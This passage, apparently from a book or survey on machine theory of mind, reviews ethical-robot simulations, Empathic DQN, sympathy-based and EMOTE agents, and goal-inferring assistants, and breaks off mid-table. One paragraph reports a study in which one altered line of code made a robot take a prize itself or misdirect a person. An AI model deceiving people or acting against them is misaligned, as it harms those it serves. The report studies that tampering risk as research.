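In the physical version, robot A had the engine, and a second robot, H, stood in for the person. The hole was a virtual square, 60 cm across, which H could not detect. Every half second, the engine tested about 30 destinations for A and simulated ten seconds ahead for each. It could simulate these roughly 300 seconds in time because the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time. The simulator ran on a laptop and overhead tracking cameras supplied the positions, so A did not work out the scene with its own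 sensors and computer.

The design resembles simulation theory, but the robot uses its own reasoning to predict only its own behavior. It predicts H's movement by extending H's current path in a straight line, and repeats the prediction every half second to correct errors. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) therefore classifies the ethical robot as a hybrid that simulates itself and uses a simple "ballistic" theory of the other.

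### One robot in danger, then two

When A was alone, it steered around the hole and reached its goal every time. When H drove straight toward the hole, A left its route as soon as the engine predicted that H would fall in. In every run, A cut in front of H, H's obstacle avoidance turned it away, and A then continued to its goal.

The researchers then added H2, a second stand-in for a person, and started both stand-ins at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, A saved one of them 16 times, both three times and neither 14 times. Winfield (2014) writes in a blog post, *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, that there was clearly time to save one. The videos showed A start toward one robot, detect the danger to the other, change course and reach neither in time.

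Robot A dithered because the two rescues scored about the same and the engine kept no record of the rescue already under way. The engine compared them again every half second, and a slight change in the robots' positions could reverse their ranking. The 19 partial or complete successes were also due to chance. The robots never started in exactly the same places or at the same moment, so sometimes the engine detected one danger clearly before the other.

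Winfield and colleagues decided against adding a rule for choosing between H and H2 because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That is a good reason not to program a preference for either, but it does not explain why the robot should be free to keep changing course. A commenter on Winfield's post pointed out that Asimov had dealt with this in *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot facing an exact tie picks at random and then sticks to its choice.

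Role reversal supports Asimov's solution. Over the 33 runs, A saved 22 of the 66 robots in danger, so each had a one in three chance of being saved. If A had tossed a coin and kept to the result, and had been as reliable as it was with H alone, each would have had at least a one in two chance. Anyone who might be in the place of either H or H2 would prefer the coin toss. This argument works only because the two robots are alike, and it would not settle whether to save a child or an adult.

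### Corridors and pedestrians

*Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, by Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), used the engine to protect the robot that carried it. The robot had to travel the length of a corridor past five robots moving at random, which stood in for people absorbed in their phones. If another robot came within 22 cm at any moment in the simulation, the engine treated the action as unsafe and gave it a penalty large enough to rule it out in practice. The simulation also included the other robots' obstacle avoidance, so it could predict how they would turn away from walls and one another.

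According to Robohub's article of the same name, the "danger ratio", which reflects how often another robot came too close, fell from about 20% to zero on average. The article calls the extra time and distance relatively small. Scientific American reports that the robot took 50% longer to get through than when it went straight ahead without predicting. That delay might be acceptable for a robot carrying hospital laundry, but not for one delivering an overdue blood sample.

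In a follow-up, two robots with the same engine approached each other head-on, each expecting the other to keep going straight. In four of five runs they passed without trouble. In the fifth, both turned into each other's path at the same moment and briefly dodged back and forth, as people do on a pavement, before getting past.

Winfield suggests that this run arguably demonstrates false beliefs, since each robot wrongly predicted the other's path. But passing the Sally-Anne task takes a model of someone else's false belief, whereas each of these robots had a wrong belief of its own and no representation of what the other expected. Winfield recognised only afterwards that the experiments were relevant to theory of mind, and he is sure that none of the robots would pass Premack and Woodruff's tests.

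One of his examples does use simulation for both agents. A robot watches another travel to a goal and simulates the routes it could take there with its own abilities. If the other robot goes around an obstacle when the direct route is open, the observer concludes that the detour was part of the goal and copies it. If something blocks the direct route, the observer concludes that the detour was forced and later goes straight to the goal. The observer reasons as in inverse planning, but compares simulated routes instead of calculating a posterior.

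### A humanoid that takes orders

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) moved the approach to NAO robots, humanoids about 60 cm tall. A red robot stood in for the person, and a blue one had the engine. The robots could go to two places, one marked as dangerous. The blue robot inferred from the red robot's gaze which place it was heading for. It then simulated going to either place, or to one of three points on the red robot's predicted path, and left out any point it could not reach before the red robot.

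The engine scored the red robot's safety by its predicted final distance *d*, in metres, from the dangerous place:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

This gives 0.08 at the dangerous place, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at 50 cm. If the result was above 0.75 (a distance of more than about 36 cm), the engine ranked the action by the blue robot's own safety and by whether the action obeyed an order from the red robot. Otherwise, only the red robot's safety counted.

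The blue robot behaved as Asimov's three laws require in all four test situations. On its own, it avoided the dangerous place, but it went there when ordered to. When the red robot walked toward danger, the blue one stepped into its path and stopped it. When the blue robot had an order to go elsewhere and the red robot was in danger, it stopped the red robot before carrying out the order.

To prevent needless switching, the engine also changed course only if the best action scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best. Even so, Winfield reports that in three out of five trials with two robots in danger, run with the same code, the blue robot started toward one and then switched to the other. He calls it "pathologically indecisive".

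These results show the method works on two quite different machines, but under favourable conditions. Each "person" was a robot running a simple program that the designers knew. The red robot walked at 3 cm per second and the blue one at 8, so the rescuer had time to step in. A person walks at more than a metre per second and may go around a robot that gets in the way.

By default, the robot also assumes the other agent is unaware of the danger, without checking what that agent has seen. In one extension, the robot can call out "danger!". If the other agent answers "ok, understood", the robot changes its model of that agent from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and does not intervene. This lets the other agent's own judgment affect what the robot does.

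### Where the scores come from

The simulator can predict that a person will end up in the hole, but it cannot determine that this is bad. The designers chose the 10 in the table, the 4 for a collision and the 36 cm beyond which the red robot counts as safe. Robohub explains that "bad" means unsafe if the aim is a safer robot, and something else if the aim is an ethical one. Vanderelst and Winfield's robot assumes that the person walks in a straight line to the goal, stops when the robot is within half a metre, is safer further from the danger and prefers having orders followed. The last two are assumptions about what is good for the person, and the robot does not revise them as it learns more about someone.

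So the robots meet the fourth requirement of the golden rule, knowing how good or bad an outcome is for the other, only where the designers' scores happen to be right. A hole is a convenient test because everyone wants to stay out of it. But suppose Ruth climbs on a stool to get her mother's cup from the top shelf. If a fall scores 10 and an unwanted obstruction scores 4, the robot will block her, even if she knows the risk and thinks the cup is worth it.

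A different problem arises when the designers leave an outcome out of the scores. Suppose the robot is about to take the cup to the dishwasher, and its scores cover only falls and collisions. Ruth is equally safe whatever it does, so the rule allows any action that is safe for the robot, including one that ruins the cup. A more accurate simulator would predict the damage to the glaze in more detail, but the damage would still score 0.

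Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, worked on formally verifying the engine's choices. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how, to do this, they replaced the scores with logical rules that compare outcomes by how severe they are and whether a human or a robot suffers them. Formal verification can prove that the robot follows its ranking of outcomes, but Ruth would object to the ranking itself.

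The robots do not meet the fifth requirement, role reversal. The humanoid calculates its own safety and the red robot's with the same formula and constants, but it never evaluates its own act from the other's position, for example by simulating what it is like to be stopped on the way to a goal. Winfield describes a variant that would allow a version of this, in which a robot starts the whole engine from the other agent's situation and models that agent exactly as it models itself. This would amount to the own-preference reading of the rule, and it would suit two identical robots better than a robot and Ruth.

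The robots do meet the sixth requirement, an effect on what the agent does, because the scores determine the action. Anyone who can alter the scores can therefore control what the robot does. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) changed a single line of code to turn a robot that helped a "person" win a guessing game into one that took the prize itself, and then into one that pointed the person to the wrong answer. They warn that the risk of such tampering raises serious doubts about building ethical decisions into driverless cars and other safety-critical machines.

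As a next step, Winfield proposed having robots explain themselves. A care robot could answer "what would you do if I fell down?" by simulating that situation and describing the action it would choose. Ruth could then learn in advance that it would block the stool, although she would still need someone to change the scores. In 2018 this was a thought experiment. A later paper, *Experiments in artificial culture*, describes an engine on the same scale as the 2014 one, testing about 30 actions ten seconds ahead.

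Recent work on simulating others before acting has turned to learned models. Alcedo and colleagues (2026) replace Winfield's hand-written simulator with a learned world model, but their robot uses it only to follow the other agent, so the question of what is good for that agent barely arises. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, point out that Winfield's design strongly resembles model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent plans with a model of its environment. Their agent learns from experience what outcomes are worth and uses those values to judge the other agent's position.

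## Empathic DQN: the golden rule with the machine's own values

Winfield's designers had to decide in advance what score to give a fall or a collision. An agent that learns by trial and error develops its own scores, because it has to estimate how good each situation is for itself. Some researchers have built agents that reuse these estimates to understand another agent or to look after it. Such an agent doesn't need a list of scores for the other agent, but the method works only to the extent that the two are alike.

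### Which goal would make me do that?

In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) built agents that infer another player's goal by working out what their own goal would have been if they had acted as that player did. The method is called self-other modelling.

Each agent has one neural network. Its inputs are the state of the game, the agent's own goal and its guess at the other player's goal, and it outputs a probability for each action. To interpret the other player's last move, the agent runs the same network from the other's position, with the two goals exchanged. It then adjusts its guess at the other's goal, usually ten times per move, so that the network gives a higher probability to the move the other made. The network's weights don't change during these adjustments. Leonardo reused its own repertoire of tasks in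 much the same way, but this agent learned its repertoire.

In one test, two agents collected coins of three colours from a grid. Each had a colour of its own, which the other could not see, and they shared a reward:

reward = (coins in A's colour)² + (coins in B's colour)² − (coins in the third colour)²

The counts include both agents' coins. If they collect three in A's colour, two in B's and one in the third, the reward is 9 + 4 − 1 = 12. If that last coin had been in B's colour, the reward would have been 9 + 9 = 18. Agents can therefore get a higher reward by working out their partner's colour early. Agents with self-other modelling collected clearly more coins in their partner's colour than in the third one. Some comparison agents learned to predict their partner's next action correctly about half the time, but they collected as many coins in the third colour as in their partner's.

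In another test, two agents competed for scarce ingredients, and only one of them could complete its recipe. Agents that used self-other modelling won about 75–80% of the games against agents without it, so working out what another agent needs is as useful for competing with it as for helping it.

The third game required cooperation. Each agent had a goal behind a door, and a door stayed open only while an agent sat on its switch at the other end of the grid. So one agent had to give up its own goal and hold the door for the other. Self-other modelling had only a small advantage, partly because the agents first had to learn both roles. An agent that had never held a door could not use its own network to understand another agent that was holding one.

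The agents correctly identified the other player's goal and kept to that answer until the end in about 60–80% of episodes across the three games. All the players had trained on the same kinds of goal. Raileanu and colleagues left it to future work to model players who differ from the agent or whom it has never met. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later paper on inferring other agents' intentions, cites their work.

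### Swapping places

Empathic DQN, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2019, estimates how well off it would be in another agent's position and takes that estimate into account when choosing actions. It does not try to infer the other agent's goal. A DQN, or deep Q-network, is a neural network that learns action values. As in inverse planning, Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of how well it will do after taking action *a* in state *s*, but here later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step.

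The agent learns two sets of action values. The ordinary set, Q, counts only its own rewards. The empathic set, Q-emp, also counts the other agent, and the agent chooses its actions by it. Learning goes as follows:

1. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-emp, apart from occasional random moves, and observes its reward r and the new state s′.
2. It moves Q toward its own target, which is r + γ × (its best Q in s′).
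3. It constructs a second version of s′ in which it and the other agent have swapped places.
4. It looks up its best Q in the swapped state, which is how well it would expect to do if it stood where the other stands.
5. It moves Q-emp toward a weighted average of the two:

target = β × [r + γ × (best Q in s′)] + (1 − β) × γ × (best Q in swapped s′)

The weight β sets how selfish the agent is. At β = 1 it is an ordinary DQN, and at β = 0 it pursues only its estimate of the other agent's reward.

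Suppose a robot earns 1 point for each step it survives, and γ is 0.9. A robot that is safe forever expects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A cat shares the room, and each can hurt the other in a collision. If the robot runs into the cat, the danger is gone and its own target is 10, but the best Q in the swapped state is 0, because there the robot would be the one hurt. If it steps aside, some danger remains. Say that the future is now worth 9 from either position. Its own target is then 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, and the cat's share is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The robot runs into the cat if

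10β > 9.1β + 8.1(1 − β)

which is true only when β is above 0.9. Even a fairly selfish robot would step aside.

Both "best Q" terms come from the selfish values. The estimate therefore assumes that the robot will look after only itself from the next step on, and that the other agent will act as capably as the robot would in its position. The formula counts only what the other can expect after the step, not what it gains or loses during it, so an injury matters only if it reduces the other's expected future rewards.

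The third step is role reversal, the fifth of the six requirements, which none of the earlier systems performs. But the agent evaluates the other's situation by its own values, so this is the own-preference reading of the golden rule.

### A cat and nine batteries

Bussmann and colleagues tested the agent in two gridworlds. The first was the room with the cat, and the cat moved at random. In a collision, the agent above or to the right harmed the other. The episode ended if the robot was harmed, while the cat simply disappeared if it was.

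More selfish robots harmed the cat more often and survived longer on average, because the cat was the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots learned more slowly, but they eventually managed to stay alive without harming the cat. An ordinary DQN that lost 100 points for each harm also learned to spare the cat, but a designer has to think of the cat beforehand to set that penalty, whereas the empathic robot needed only to learn that collisions were bad for itself.

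In the second gridworld, a robot shares a room with a person and nine batteries. The first battery each agent collects is worth 1.0 to that agent, the second 0.9, the third 0.8, and so on. A robot that considers only itself will therefore collect every battery it can, though the person would gain more from some of them.

A simplified version with a single step shows how the weight works. The robot holds three batteries, so the next one is worth 0.7 to it. The person has none, so the same battery is worth 1.0 to them. Assume that the person will get it if the robot leaves it. Taking the battery is worth β × 0.7 and leaving it is worth (1 − β) × 1.0, so the robot leaves it when

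1 − β > 0.7β, that is, when β < 1 / 1.7 = 0.588

At a weight of 0.5, the robot prefers to take a battery only when it holds fewer than the person does, which evens out the shares. At 0.75, it would take seven before leaving one for a person who had none. At 0.25, it would not take its first until the person had seven.

In the experiment too, the less selfish the robot was, the fewer batteries it collected. Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller of the two agents' rewards, divided by the sum of both. If the robot has three batteries (2.7 points) and the person gets one (1.0), equality is 2 × 1.0 / 3.7 = 0.54. If the robot takes all four, the person gets nothing and equality is 0. Equality was highest at a weight of 0.5. At 1, the robot took too many batteries, and at 0.25 it ended up with fewer than the person.

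The two experiments show that an agent can learn consideration from its own experience when the other's stakes are the same as its own. They do not test cases where the stakes differ. A collision was as bad for the cat as for the robot, and the person's batteries lost value at the same rate as the robot's. The person also wandered at random, so a battery the robot left was worth less in practice than one it collected itself.

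The robot also saw only a 5 × 5 window around itself, but the program helped it by building the swapped state even when the cat was outside that window, which requires knowing where everything is. The researchers also wrote the code for the swap by hand. A real robot would have to find the other agent, work out what is around it, and predict what its own sensors would register in that position. Bussmann and colleagues suggest combining object detection with a learned world model to do this. Estimates of the swapped state are also less reliable if the robot has never been in a comparable one, so the researchers propose rewarding it for going where others often go.

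### A socket for the cat

Bussmann and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness. A robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat gains nothing from a wall socket. Suppose that, by the robot's values, a place beside the socket is worth 5 points more than anywhere else, and that the robot loses 1 point by carrying the cat there. If β is the weight it gives its own reward, it will carry the cat when 5 × (1 − β) > β, or when β is below 0.833. A completely selfish robot would leave the cat alone. The lower β is, the more reward the robot will give up to move the cat, so the same setting that protects the cat from collisions sends it to the socket. A robot rewarded for empty surfaces would clear away Ruth's cup for the same reason, and the less selfish it was, the further it would go out of its way to do so.

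The researchers suggest several remedies:

- **Project only harms.** This follows the silver rule, and a robot would no longer move the cat for the cat's enjoyment. But if the robot loses points when its charge runs low, it will still think that the cat needs the socket. It will also miss harms that it cannot suffer, such as being shut in a room without water.
- **Label the rewards.** The robot could separate physical harm, which is bad for most bodies, from rewards specific to its task, and project only the former. Someone has to supply the labels, or the robot has to learn them. People also differ among themselves, and Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a food that one person finds delicious and another disgusting.
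- **Let the other agent object.** The cat could signal when something very bad has happened to it, and the robot could learn that its empathy had failed. This would teach the robot a lot, but only after it had done the harm.
- **Learn the other's rewards from its behaviour.** The robot's own values would then serve as a first guess when it met a new kind of agent.

Empathic DQN also considers only one other agent. With several, the robot could average its estimates for them or take the lowest. If an act is worth 8 to one person and −2 to another, a robot using the average (3) would go ahead, while one using the minimum (−2) would refrain. The researchers acknowledge that choosing between these methods is a question for moral philosophy.

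A golden-rule test can work without a model of the other agent. *The Golden Rule as a Heuristic to Measure the Fairness of Texts* (Izzidien and Stillwell, 2021) classifies the act in a sentence as fair or unfair by having a language model fill in a missing word. For example, the model fills the gap in "a man would … like to be murdered" with "not".

### People who imagine instead of asking

Evidence from people suggests that the robot may not get the socket right even if it tries to imagine being a cat, instead of being a robot where the cat is. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, ran 25 experiments in which they asked some participants to imagine being another person and gave others no such instruction. The tasks included judging emotions from faces and postures, telling real smiles from fake ones, spotting lies, and predicting a spouse's tastes and preferred activities.

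In a survey beforehand, about two thirds of 336 people predicted that taking the other person's perspective would make participants more accurate. It did not consistently do so. If anything, it made them slightly less accurate, and it sometimes made them more confident. Nautilus describes a test in which couples who had been together for ten years on average expected to get about 13 of 20 answers right but got five.

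The instruction made participants rely less on their own views, but whatever they used instead was no better. Eyal and colleagues point out that giving up one's own view helps only if the other person's view is different. They cite a 1987 experiment in which married couples would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately by assuming they agreed on everything.

Talking to the other person did help in the final experiment. Epley and Eyal (2019), in *Through a looking glass, darkly*, recommend this as the most widely effective method and argue that perspective taking improves accuracy only in very specific circumstances.

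Empathic DQN can still be useful, because a standard DQN doesn't take the cat into account and even a rough guess can improve on that. Eyal and colleagues' participants, by contrast, were already trying to understand the other person. Projection is also a reasonable guess between spouses, who tend to have similar tastes, or between the robot and the cat in a game where a collision is bad for both. It is a much weaker guess between a cleaning robot and Ruth. The swap gives the robot new information about where she is but none about what she values, so repeating it won't improve the guess.

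### Sympathy with inferred rewards

Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object that Empathic DQN gives the other agent the learner's own goals. Their agent takes up the remedy of learning the other's rewards from its behaviour. It trains a network to predict the other's actions, treats the network's outputs as the other's action values, and then runs the learning target backwards:

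reward = Q(s, a) − γ × (best Q in s′)

The agent learns from a mixture of its own rewards, with weight β, and the other's inferred rewards, with weight 1 − β. Here β changes with the situation:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−cρ))

The number ρ compares how good the next state is for the other agent and for the learner. It is near −1 when the state is much worse for the other agent and near 1 when it is much worse for the learner. With c = 1, β is 0.27 at one extreme, 0.5 when the two are equally well off, and 0.73 at the other extreme. The learner is therefore most considerate when the next state is much worse for the other agent than for itself.

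Senadeera and colleagues tested this in Pac-Man, with the learner as Pac-Man and a ghost that chased it 80% of the time. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man could gain 50 points by harming the ghost. In the smallest maze, the average β was 0.27 for moves that harmed the ghost and 0.86 for moves that got Pac-Man killed. The formula doesn't allow a value as high as 0.86 if the learner predicts the next states accurately, so its predictions were probably inaccurate. The sympathetic Pac-Man harmed the ghost less often than a selfish one and also won more often. The researchers suspect that always avoiding the ghost is an easier strategy to learn.

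The ghost wants to kill Pac-Man, so it raises the same problem as the thief who wants to keep the stolen goods. A fixed weight would give that wish the same influence in every situation, whereas the changing weight protects Pac-Man when its life is at stake. Kong, Huang and colleagues address a related risk in games where agents' interests partly conflict. Their LASE agents cooperate by giving gifts and use inferred social relationships to avoid being exploited.

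The inferred rewards are the weak point. In the smallest maze, the learner estimated that the ghost lost 290 points when harmed and 257 for taking any step, but gained only 28 for killing Pac-Man. In a game where the learner could open a door for another agent, it estimated that the open door was worth 10.8 points to that agent in one layout and −2.3 in another, although the agent was after the same kind of pellets in both.

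Comparing the two agents' rewards also requires a common unit. Senadeera and colleagues rescale the inferred rewards so that their sizes add up to the same total as the learner's own. This assumes that both agents care equally strongly overall. It also spreads errors, because overestimating the size of one reward shrinks all the others. The ghost's supposed dislike of walking, for example, made up about 40% of its total.

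### Learning what corresponds to what

*EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2024) returns to the learner's own values but makes the swap more flexible. The paper's example is someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice. When she sees another person enjoy liquorice, she won't understand the pleasure directly, but she will if she imagines the liquorice is chocolate.

The 2023 preprint of *EMOTE* gives a similar example with pellets. Agent 1 wants green pellets and Agent 2 wants red ones. Agent 2 has a red pellet to its left and a green one below it, so it goes left. In the same position, Agent 1 would go down. If the colours are swapped, Agent 1 also goes left, so its action values for the altered scene can stand in for Agent 2's values for the real one.

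A neural network called the Imagination Network learns to make such alterations. It is trained to produce a scene in which the learner would do what the other agent did, while changing the real scene as little as possible. The learner can then recover the other agent's rewards from its action values with the same formula as before. Those values come from the learner's own network, so they are already on a similar scale and don't need rescaling.

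Senadeera and colleagues also claim that the method finds a single answer where inverse reinforcement learning usually allows many. An agent that walks from A to B may like B or dislike A, and the method uses the learner's own values to decide which. Relying on those values is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable. The answer also depends on the preference for small changes, because the learner might go left in one imagined scene to reach a pellet and in another to escape a threat.

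The researchers tested two versions of EMOTE, one that alters a scene feature by feature and one that alters the whole image at once. In the door games, only the learner could open the door, and either the other agent was locked in or one of its pellets was behind the door. In the harm games, the learner could earn points by harming the other agent. The numbers are percentages.

| Game and result | Selfish | Sympathy, 2022 | EMOTE, by feature | EMOTE, whole image | Hand-coded swap |
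|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other agent locked in: opens door | 44 | 99 | 99 | 83 | 100 |
| One pellet locked away: opens door | 9 | 17 | 40 | 38 | 19 |
| Harm game 1: harms the other | 50 | 45 | 24 | 17 | 10 |
| Harm game 1: wins | 46 | 26 | 40 | 41 | 34 |
| Harm game 2: harms the other | 29 | 12 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Harm game 2: wins | 73 | 31 | 44 | 47 | 33 |

Many of these figures have a margin of 10 to 15 points either way, so the small differences mean little. EMOTE was clearly more considerate than the selfish agent, but its win rate in the second harm game was more than 25 points lower. The hand-coded swap did the least harm in both harm games because its designers already knew which features corresponded to each other. When one pellet was locked away, the other agent benefited from the open door only later, and even EMOTE opened it less than half the time.

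EMOTE can handle the liquorice case, which Empathic DQN cannot. It would work for the cat and the socket if the cat wanted something else about as much as the robot wants to be plugged in. But the learner has to watch the other agent act and have something comparable in its own experience. Senadeera and colleagues acknowledge that the model will be crude if the other agent's goals are richer than the learner's, and may fail if the two have little in common, for example if one collects objects and the other explores.

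Ruth's attachment to her mother's cup has both problems. She has never done anything to protect it, so the robot has no behaviour to match. If she snatched it out of the dishwasher one day, a robot whose rewards had only ever depended on clean surfaces could at most infer that she values the cup about as much as it values a clean table.

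## Assistants that infer a person's goal and then act for it

An assistant can infer what Ruth is trying to do, adopt that goal, and help her achieve it. It does not have to translate her wants into its own values, as EMOTE does. Among working systems, this approach comes closest to the other's-preference reading of the golden rule, because the robot's own preference for clean surfaces plays no part. But the robot has to act on the goal it infers, which may be wrong.

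### Handing over the right cup

Suppose Ruth is going to make a hot drink, and a robot by the cupboard can hand her either a teacup or a coffee mug. The right one is worth 1 to her and the wrong one costs her 3. The robot can also ask which she wants, which costs 0.2 for the interruption, and then hand over the right one. If *p* is the probability that she wants the teacup, then

value of handing over the teacup = p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

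value of asking first = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

In the corridor with the apples and the bread, Bayesian inverse planning gave a posterior of 0.881 after one step. If Ruth's first step gives the robot the same probability that she wants the teacup, handing it over is worth 0.52 and asking is worth 0.8, so the robot asks. A second step in the same direction raises the probability to 0.982, above the 0.95 at which the two values are equal. Handing over the teacup is then worth 0.93, so the robot does it without asking.

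The teacup is the robot's best guess in both cases. A robot that simply acted on its best guess would hand over the teacup after the first step and be wrong about one time in eight.

The robot can also wait. After one step, the probability that Ruth's next step goes the same way is about 0.79. If it doesn't, the posterior falls back to 0.5 and the robot has to ask. On average, waiting is worth 0.79 × 0.93 + 0.21 × 0.8 = 0.90, so it is better than asking at once if the delay reduces the value by less than 0.1.

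All this depends on how bad a mistake would be for Ruth. If the harm from handing her the wrong cup were 30 instead of 3, the robot would need a probability above 0.993 before acting. So it has to know the size of that harm, which is part of the fourth requirement and is not included in any posterior over her goals.

### Early designs that adopt another's values

Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed an agent that learns what another agent values without seeing its actions. The agent repeats one action in a given state for a while and counts how often that state recurs, then does the same with a different action. If the state recurs more often after the first action, the agent concludes that the other agent likes that action's results, and uses the relative frequency as an estimate of their value.

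In their test, two agents acted at the same time in a small artificial world, and each affected what happened next. The second agent earned least when the first pursued only its own rewards. When the first agent added its estimates of the second's values to its own rewards, the second earned almost as much as when the first could see the second's rewards directly.

The method works in this world because the second agent has learned to steer towards whatever rewards it. People can return to things for other reasons. If a robot played the radio in Ruth's kitchen for a week and then left it off for a week, it might find that she came in more often in the first week, but she could have been coming in to turn it off. The method also burdens the second agent, because the first has to keep repeating an action to find out that the second dislikes it.

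*Empathic Autonomous Agents* (Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren, 2019) describes an agent for handling conflicts with other agents. It pursues its own interest as long as every agent would find the outcome acceptable. Otherwise, it looks for the acceptable outcome that is best for all of them together. In one example, two vehicles reach a bottleneck that only one can enter at a time. Vehicle A needs 20 time units to get through and B needs 10. Each vehicle starts with a score of 1 and loses 0.01 for every time unit it waits.

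| Outcome | A's score | B's score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drives, B waits | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A waits, B drives | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

Two agents of the simplest type each pick their favorite outcome and expect the other to go along with it, so both drive and they crash. More advanced versions also consider what will happen if the other agent reasons the same way, and they agree that A should wait.

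Kampik and colleagues multiply the scores instead of adding them, because a product favours more equal outcomes. In their second example, two friends choose a concert. Hearing Bach together is worth 6 to the first friend and 1.1 to the second, and hearing Mozart together is worth 3 to the first and 4 to the second. Adding the scores slightly favours Bach, at 7.1 to 7, while multiplying them clearly favours Mozart, at 12 to 6.6. One version of the agent chooses Mozart. The most advanced version chooses Bach, but this seems to come from a mistake in the example, which leaves the first friend free to attend a third concert from which he is banned.

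These agents don't infer anything about each other. The designers supply every score, and a shared system of values makes the scores comparable. Kampik and colleagues suggest that inverse reinforcement learning could provide the scores instead, but inferred rewards have no common unit, as in Senadeera and colleagues' work.

### Words and movements together

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whose inverse planner could recognise a goal from a failed plan, later built an assistant that uses this kind of inference. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes CLIPS, which infers a person's goal from their actions and words. An inverse planner works out how well each goal explains the person's movements, and a language model estimates how likely someone with that goal would be to say what the person said. CLIPS combines the two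 using Bayes' rule.

In the example with the cups, suppose Ruth has taken one step and then says "the small one, please". Both cups are fairly small, but the teacup is smaller. If the language model gives the sentence a probability of 0.6 when she wants the teacup and 0.2 when she wants the mug, the posterior for the teacup is

(0.881 × 0.6) / (0.881 × 0.6 + 0.119 × 0.2) = 0.957

This is just above 0.95, which required both the step and the sentence, so the robot can now hand over the teacup.

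The researchers tested CLIPS in the gridworld with keys and locked doors and in a simulated home. CLIPS identified goals much more accurately and helped more efficiently than an inverse planner that ignored language, a language model that followed instructions literally, and GPT-4V. It could resolve ambiguous requests and correct for incomplete ones. For example, if someone asks for one key but will need two, an assistant that knows the goal can fetch both.

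CLIPS's conclusions about people's goals and how to help them also correlated strongly with those of human raters. This is good evidence that it helps in the way people think an assistant should. But the raters' views only stand in for those of the person being helped, and Eyal and colleagues found that people are often wrong about what even their spouses want.

### Steering people until they show their goal

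Both asking and waiting have a cost, and sometimes a robot can avoid it by changing what the person does next. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, had robots guide people toward "critical decision points". These are situations in which people with different goals would do different things. To find them, the robot adds up, for every pair of possible goals, how much the person's predicted next actions differ:

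M(situation) = sum over pairs of goals of D(actions with goal 1, actions with goal 2)

D can be any symmetric measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. A common choice is half the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose the person is making either a salad or a stew, both of which need kale. While the kale is on the shelf, someone with either goal would fetch it, so D is 0. Once it is on the table, a person making salad might put it in the bowl with probability 0.9 and in the pan with probability 0.1, and a person making stew would do the reverse. D is then 0.8, and where the person puts the kale is strong evidence of which dish they are making.

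The robot plans up to four actions ahead, alternating its own with the person's. It prefers actions that are useful for many recipes and that lead the person to a choice that reveals which recipe they are making. In one example, it cannot tell whether the person is making oatmeal or a parfait, so it fetches a spoon, which both need, and leaves the person to fetch either salt or sugar.

In simulations with 30 recipes that took 18.7 steps on average, this robot and its partner needed only 0.70 extra steps. A robot that chose whatever would change its beliefs most needed 7.02 extra steps, because it often committed to specific ingredients, such as an onion, that turned out to be wrong. A robot that looked for decision points but ignored earlier actions needed 9.46, and one that inferred the goal without trying to reveal it needed 11.0.

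The simulated people followed correct sequences for the same recipes that the researchers had used to train the robot's goal predictor, so they never did anything it was unprepared for. In the tests with a real robot, one of the researchers cooked two meals. The new method again did best, with one extra step for one meal and three for the other, compared with seven to ten for the other methods. These results show that the method can run on a real robot, but not how well it would help people who don't know how it works.

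The same planner also played the seeker in hide and seek, against a hider that a researcher drove by remote control. The seeker first let the hider see it, so that the hider fled toward a decision point. It then moved out of sight and watched which way the hider went. It caught the hider in 27 steps on average, while a seeker that just tried to get close needed 24 more steps.

Most cooks would not mind a partner fetching the spoon first, but people might object if a robot stood in a doorway to see which way they would turn. The kitchen planner scores its actions on how well they fit many recipes and how much they will reveal about the person's goal, but not on whether the person would mind being steered. Asking "salad or stew?" interrupts the person, but it also lets them know that the robot is trying to find out what they want.

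### The cost of trusting the best guess

Self-driving cars often have to act before they have enough evidence of what other drivers want, and they cannot ask. Researchers model the problem as a game in which each driver's plan is the best response to everyone else's. In an inverse game, they infer each driver's goal from the drivers' movements. Most earlier methods used maximum likelihood, which picks the goal that makes the observed movements most probable and ignores how common that goal is.

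Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, trained a neural network on recordings of simulated drivers without giving it the drivers' goals. The network uses another car's last few movements to draw 1,000 samples from the posterior over that car's goals in about 7 milliseconds. The researchers tested it at a junction where an oncoming car was equally likely to turn left, across the robot car's path, or to go straight on. Until the oncoming car reached the junction, both goals explained its movements almost equally well. In one run, the maximum-likelihood method, which uses only the single most likely goal, picked "straight on", and the robot car drove ahead and could not stop in time.

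The table shows how often the two cars collided in simulation when the other car turned left. The researchers counted a collision whenever the cars came closer together than they ever did in runs where the robot car knew the other car's goal.

| What the robot car plans with | Other car arrives first | Robot car arrives first |
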